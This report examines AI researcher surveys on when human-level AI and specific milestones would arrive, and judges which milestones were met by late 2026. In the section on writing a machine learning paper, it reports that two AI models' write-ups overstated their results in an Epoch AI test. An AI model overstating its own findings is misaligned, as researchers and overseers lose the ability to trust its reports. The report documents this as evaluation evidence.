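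Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey again and could match 49 people's HLMI forecasts across the two surveys. For these people, the year by which HLMI was given a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant in so small a group. They also surveyed 296 researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. This new group gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 tasks, even though the question now required a lab to have achieved the task and made it public. Their forecast for AI writing a bestselling novel was 25 years earlier.

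The new sample's date for human-level AI was 2060, close to the 2016 sample's 2058 when calculated in the same way. However, the new question set a lower standard, which should be reached sooner. It required machines to outdo the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, whereas HLMI in 2016 required them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Either researchers had become more pessimistic about general progress while growing more optimistic about most of the task milestones, or the date people give for human-level AI depends little on how the question defines it.

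In the new sample, Zhang and colleagues also found no statistically significant correlation between respondents' dates for human-level AI and their dates for the tasks. With about 36 forecasts per task, they could have missed a modest correlation. Still, the two sets of forecasts seem only loosely related, so accurate task forecasts would be weak evidence that the forecasts for human-level AI are accurate.

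### Pooling tasks and jobs

People who quote the surveys' HLMI or FAOL forecasts usually give only HLMI. AI Impacts itself did this in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which gave 37 years as the headline forecast and said in parentheses that leaving out FAOL was biased. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either forecast. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

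Adamczewski therefore treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the individual curves for both. Because fewer people answered the FAOL question, Adamczewski resamples their answers so that the two questions have equal weight, then takes the median probability for each year. The pooled forecast gives the automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

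Adamczewski recommends reporting the range from 2048 to 2103 rather than 2073 alone, because a single year doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Where there is room, the spread of individual answers should also appear. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

The argument for pooling rests partly on consistency. The survey team already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, so anyone who objects to merging conflicting answers should object to that too. But those two framings ask about the same event. If respondents understood "every task" and "all occupations" as different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and accepts that a purist might call expert opinion on the question undefined or unstable.

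The pooled range of 2048 to 2103 is also narrower than the range for either question under the survey team's method, which puts the 20% and 80% years at 2031 and 2110 for HLMI and at 2051 and 2843 for FAOL. Most of the narrowing comes from using the median of the individual curves instead of their mean, the choice in which Adamczewski has very little confidence. Readers who take the pooled range as the full extent of the researchers' uncertainty will therefore underestimate it.

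## Which milestones have been reached by the end of 2026

The 2016 panel's aggregate forecast gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. If the forecast was well calibrated, about half or more of the 20 should be feasible by now. Levermore had already judged eight of them done by February 2023, and AI began writing good history essays at about that time, so the total was on course to reach that number.

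The order in which the milestones were reached is a harder test of the forecasts. The table lists nine of the original tasks, sorted by the panel's predicted dates, and two that the survey added in 2023. They are not a random sample, since they include some tasks that the panel expected very early and others that it expected very late.

| Task | 50% year, aggregate forecast | Best evidence | Verdict |
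|---|---|---|---|
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 2019 (3 years) | No winning program by 2023, and little sign of interest since | Not shown |
| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2022 (5.6) | A robot folded unfamiliar clothes for over two hours | Not shown |
| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | 2024 (8.2) | Models fix most of the real faults in a standard Python test | Reached |
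| "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", without specialized hardware | 2024 (8.4) | Nothing that covers "any" set | Not shown |
| "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40" | 2027 (11.4) | An apparently AI-generated song at No. 58 in the US | Depends on the wording |
| "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets", on two legs | 2028 (11.8) | A robot beat the human record over a half-marathon | Reached |
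| Write fiction "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2049 (33) | A bestseller on another list, flagged by an AI detector | Not shown |
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 2050 (33.8) | 118 points out of 120, against 90 for the best human | Reached |
| "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" fit for top journals, and choose which theorems to prove | 2059 (43.4) | Many solved problems, but people had posed them | Depends on the wording |
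| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem from a list "without more input from humans" | 2050 (27, from 2023) | A counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem | Reached |
| Study a given question and write a paper fit for a leading machine learning conference | After 2033 | Researchers rejected the results of two attempts | Not shown |

"Not shown" means that no public result clearly satisfies the milestone's wording. The task may still be feasible. Labs are allowed a year, so a result for a task that became feasible in mid-2026 might not appear until mid-2027.

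Three of the four tasks that the panel expected by 2024 remain unshown, while AI matched the best Putnam entrants about 25 years early.

### Code, songs and novels

The milestone of writing quicksort in Python has clearly been reached, unless training on sorting code breaks the task's conditions. By the end of 2025, the best model solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Those problems are much harder than writing quicksort.

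The pop song milestone requires a system to output a whole song, as an audio file, that is good enough for the US Top 40. Two songs came close in 2026, but each fell short for a different reason.

"Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, had reached No. 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, by early August. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated* (2026) presents evidence that a music generator called Treblo made it. The producer Medasin showed how easily Treblo could reproduce the song's vocal style, and found the program's former name in the filename of an early snippet. Treblo's own detector, which the company says has a false-positive rate below 1 in 10,000, rated the track "Very likely Treblo".

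The rapper's account is different. Catlin (2026), in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer*, reported that Fenix Flexin had admitted using AI after months of denials, but still said AI had nothing to do with the recording. Medasin alleges that the rapper took Treblo's finished output, split it into separate tracks and added real vocals to make it look authentic. If Medasin is right, Treblo output a complete song, and the song's highest chart position by then was at least 18 places below the Top 40.

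The other song, "The Adult I Dreamed Of", reached No. 1 on Melon, South Korea's largest streaming platform, on 13 November and was still there a week later. According to The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026), two professional producers planned, wrote and edited it, and used the AI tool Suno for the vocals. A song with an AI voice can therefore top a national chart, but the AI didn't compose this one by itself.

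The survey's phrase "good enough to" chart refers to a song's quality, which chart positions measure badly. A good song can fail because nobody promotes it, while "Rubberz" had a known rapper behind it and the Korean song spread as background music for short videos. The wording also sets no limit on how many songs the system may generate before a person picks the best. AI has probably reached this milestone, about a year before the forecast date, if the standard is quality, but not if the song must be an actual Top 40 hit.

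With novels, it is unclear whether a machine wrote them. Annabaa's *أول رواية مكتوبة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل قوائم الأكثر مبيعًا؟*, an Arabic version of an Atlantic article by Will Oremus, describes *Daggermouth*, a self-published romance that spent months on the USA Today bestseller list. In February 2026, Simon & Schuster paid seven figures for the book and its sequel. Researchers studying AI writing ran more than 14,000 randomly chosen Kindle books through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and found that one in five contained over 25% AI-written text. *Daggermouth* was the most popular of the thousands of self-published books they identified as substantially AI-generated.

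A detector's result is weaker evidence than an admission, and it can't show who devised the plot. If the result is right, a novel containing AI-written prose became a bestseller about 23 years before the forecast date. That would still fall short of a machine writing a whole novel that could make the New York Times list.

A French case is even weaker evidence. Diario de Cultura's *La novela francesa acusada de ser escrita con IA aumenta sus ventas* (2026) reports that sales of *C'était ça ou mourir* kept rising after critics accused its author of using AI, but the scandal itself may explain the increase.

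### Mathematics

The panel's largest errors were in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human scored 90. That exam's solutions had been public for almost a year, so the model might have seen some of them in training. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, avoids this problem because its questions were new. The forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) recorded perfect scores by several AI systems. A year earlier, no model had solved the hardest Olympiad problem.

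Unlike contest questions, the unsolved problems in the task added in 2023 have no known answers. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space transforms the vectors in that space. The question, open for decades, was whether every bounded operator must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. The paper constructs a bounded operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

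According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Checking a finished proof does not count as human input to it. Choosing the problem does not count either, because the survey allows people to supply the list. If the paper's account is correct, the milestone has been reached three years after a forecast that it would take 27.

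The more famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems that the survey gives as examples, which was proved with AI in November 2026. But a proof made with AI can involve extensive human guidance, so the invariant subspace result more clearly fits the condition "without more input from humans".

Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to solve an unsolved problem three years after reaching high-level machine intelligence. AI solved one while it was still failing at ordinary research tasks, which suggests that the respondents were wrong to treat such problems as harder than everything people do at work.

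Whether AI has met the milestone for publishable theorems depends on the words "routinely", "autonomously" and "generating" in its description. The evidence for "routinely" is strong. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the wave didn't come mainly from searching for counterexamples.

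A count of solved problems can't show that an AI worked "autonomously", because it doesn't measure how much people helped. The invariant subspace paper is good evidence on how much they helped, but it is only one paper. "Generating the theorems to prove" is a separate skill. Every problem in djbinder's ranking was famous because mathematicians had already decided it was worth solving. An AI that proves whatever it is asked to prove has done what most people would call the hard part, but it hasn't shown that it can choose a worthwhile question.

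A similar ambiguity appeared when Planned Obsolescence graded its forecasts in August. In January its author had given a 20% chance that during 2026 AI would write, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and the author thought the forecast "beaten in spirit". Others objected that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. That objection doesn't apply to the survey's task, which requires publishable theorems and doesn't mention the write-up.

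### Robots and games

The street race is the clearest success for a physical task. The Associated Press reported that in April 2026 a humanoid robot built by the phone maker Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. That is more than six minutes faster than any human has run the distance. The previous year's winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes.

At its average pace, the robot would finish the survey's 5-kilometre race in just under 12 minutes. Joshua Cheptegei took 12 minutes and 35 seconds to run 5,000 metres on a track in 2020. The robot has not raced the fastest humans over 5 kilometres, but its result leaves little doubt that it would win. That result came about two years before the panel's date.

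The experts surveyed expected robots to reach the laundry milestone six years before the race milestone. *π\*0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot that folded clothes it had never seen, in an unfamiliar home, for over two hours. The company compared the robot's speed with that of its own earlier models, whereas the survey requires it to match a shop employee. Robots have improved since, and one might now match an employee in a timed contest.

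No robot appears to have publicly completed the LEGO task, which requires assembling any LEGO set without machinery designed for the purpose. A robot that can build small models may still fail on a set with thousands of pieces.

The lack of a demonstration is stronger evidence that AI can't do a task when someone would gain from giving one. Planned Obsolescence used this reasoning for another task, organizing a wedding for 100 guests. The commercial incentive is obvious and the first wedding planned entirely by AI would make news, so the lack of any report is good evidence that AI can't yet do it. The same reasoning applies to laundry, since a robot that folded as fast as shop staff would be an excellent advertisement for the company that built it.

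The lack of reported results on Angry Birds is much less informative, because a leading lab would gain very little from beating the best players and none appears to have made a serious attempt. General game-playing has improved, however. In June 2026 Anthropic's model Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, and Planned Obsolescence counted this as playing about as well as a ten-year-old without special training. But agents playing the card game Slay the Spire won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up, even with software built for that game. Angry Birds may well be feasible in the survey's sense, but nobody can be sure until someone funds a serious attempt.

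### A machine learning paper

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the 2023 survey's research task. They gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

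Neither test settles whether the milestone has been reached. Conferences accept many papers that improve on weaker methods than the one Epoch AI chose, so that test was harder than the survey's task. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, and a paper's rivals may judge it more strictly than a conference reviewer would. But both results suggest that the milestone has not been reached, and the forecast date is still at least seven years away.

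In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm a theorem without anyone trusting the model's account of it, but in machine learning research the model must choose which experiments to run and judge honestly whether they worked.

### Questions that name a benchmark

Most of the arguments over these verdicts would disappear if the questions specified a test, a score and a date. The 2025 AI Digest survey did this by asking 421 people, most with some experience in AI, to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results.

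| Benchmark | Best score at the time (with OpenAI's o3) | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in Python projects | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

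The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on the other two. These forecasters looked only one year ahead and could extend recent trends, so their success is weak evidence about whether anyone can predict when AI will reach a milestone ten or thirty years away. They also expected unusually fast progress, with half predicting high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

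The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did worse on a similar question. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey round from late 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

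The test had only 15 problems, so the apparent error of five years comes from a gap of about three problems, between 14% and 33%. A reader commented below the article that GPT-5.2 had solved five problems, while earlier models had solved three between them, with none solving more than one.

The panel was too cautious again in spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the round opened on 20 April. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the round closed.

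Forecasting questions that name a benchmark can still be hard to resolve. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and the revision doubled the median forecaster's error. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. Another question in the same survey, on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, became void when OpenAI dropped the category. These problems are small compared with the difficulty of judging whether a song is good enough for the Top 40.

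Benchmark scores are clear, but they can mean less than they seem to. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts, and AI had passed that level on the benchmark's machine learning problems by the end of 2025. Ten months later, it could not match one human training method. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research. The forecasters had more trouble predicting effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion.

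Planned Obsolescence raises a related problem with its own milestones, which were chosen partly because they were easy to specify. Such tasks are also easier for AI, so a list of them will make progress look faster than it is across work in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried another way to make a broad question resolvable. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It then asked when more than half of its own panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert forecast was 2050. Votes are easy to count, but this method requires panelists to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology, and those colleagues could be slow to agree.
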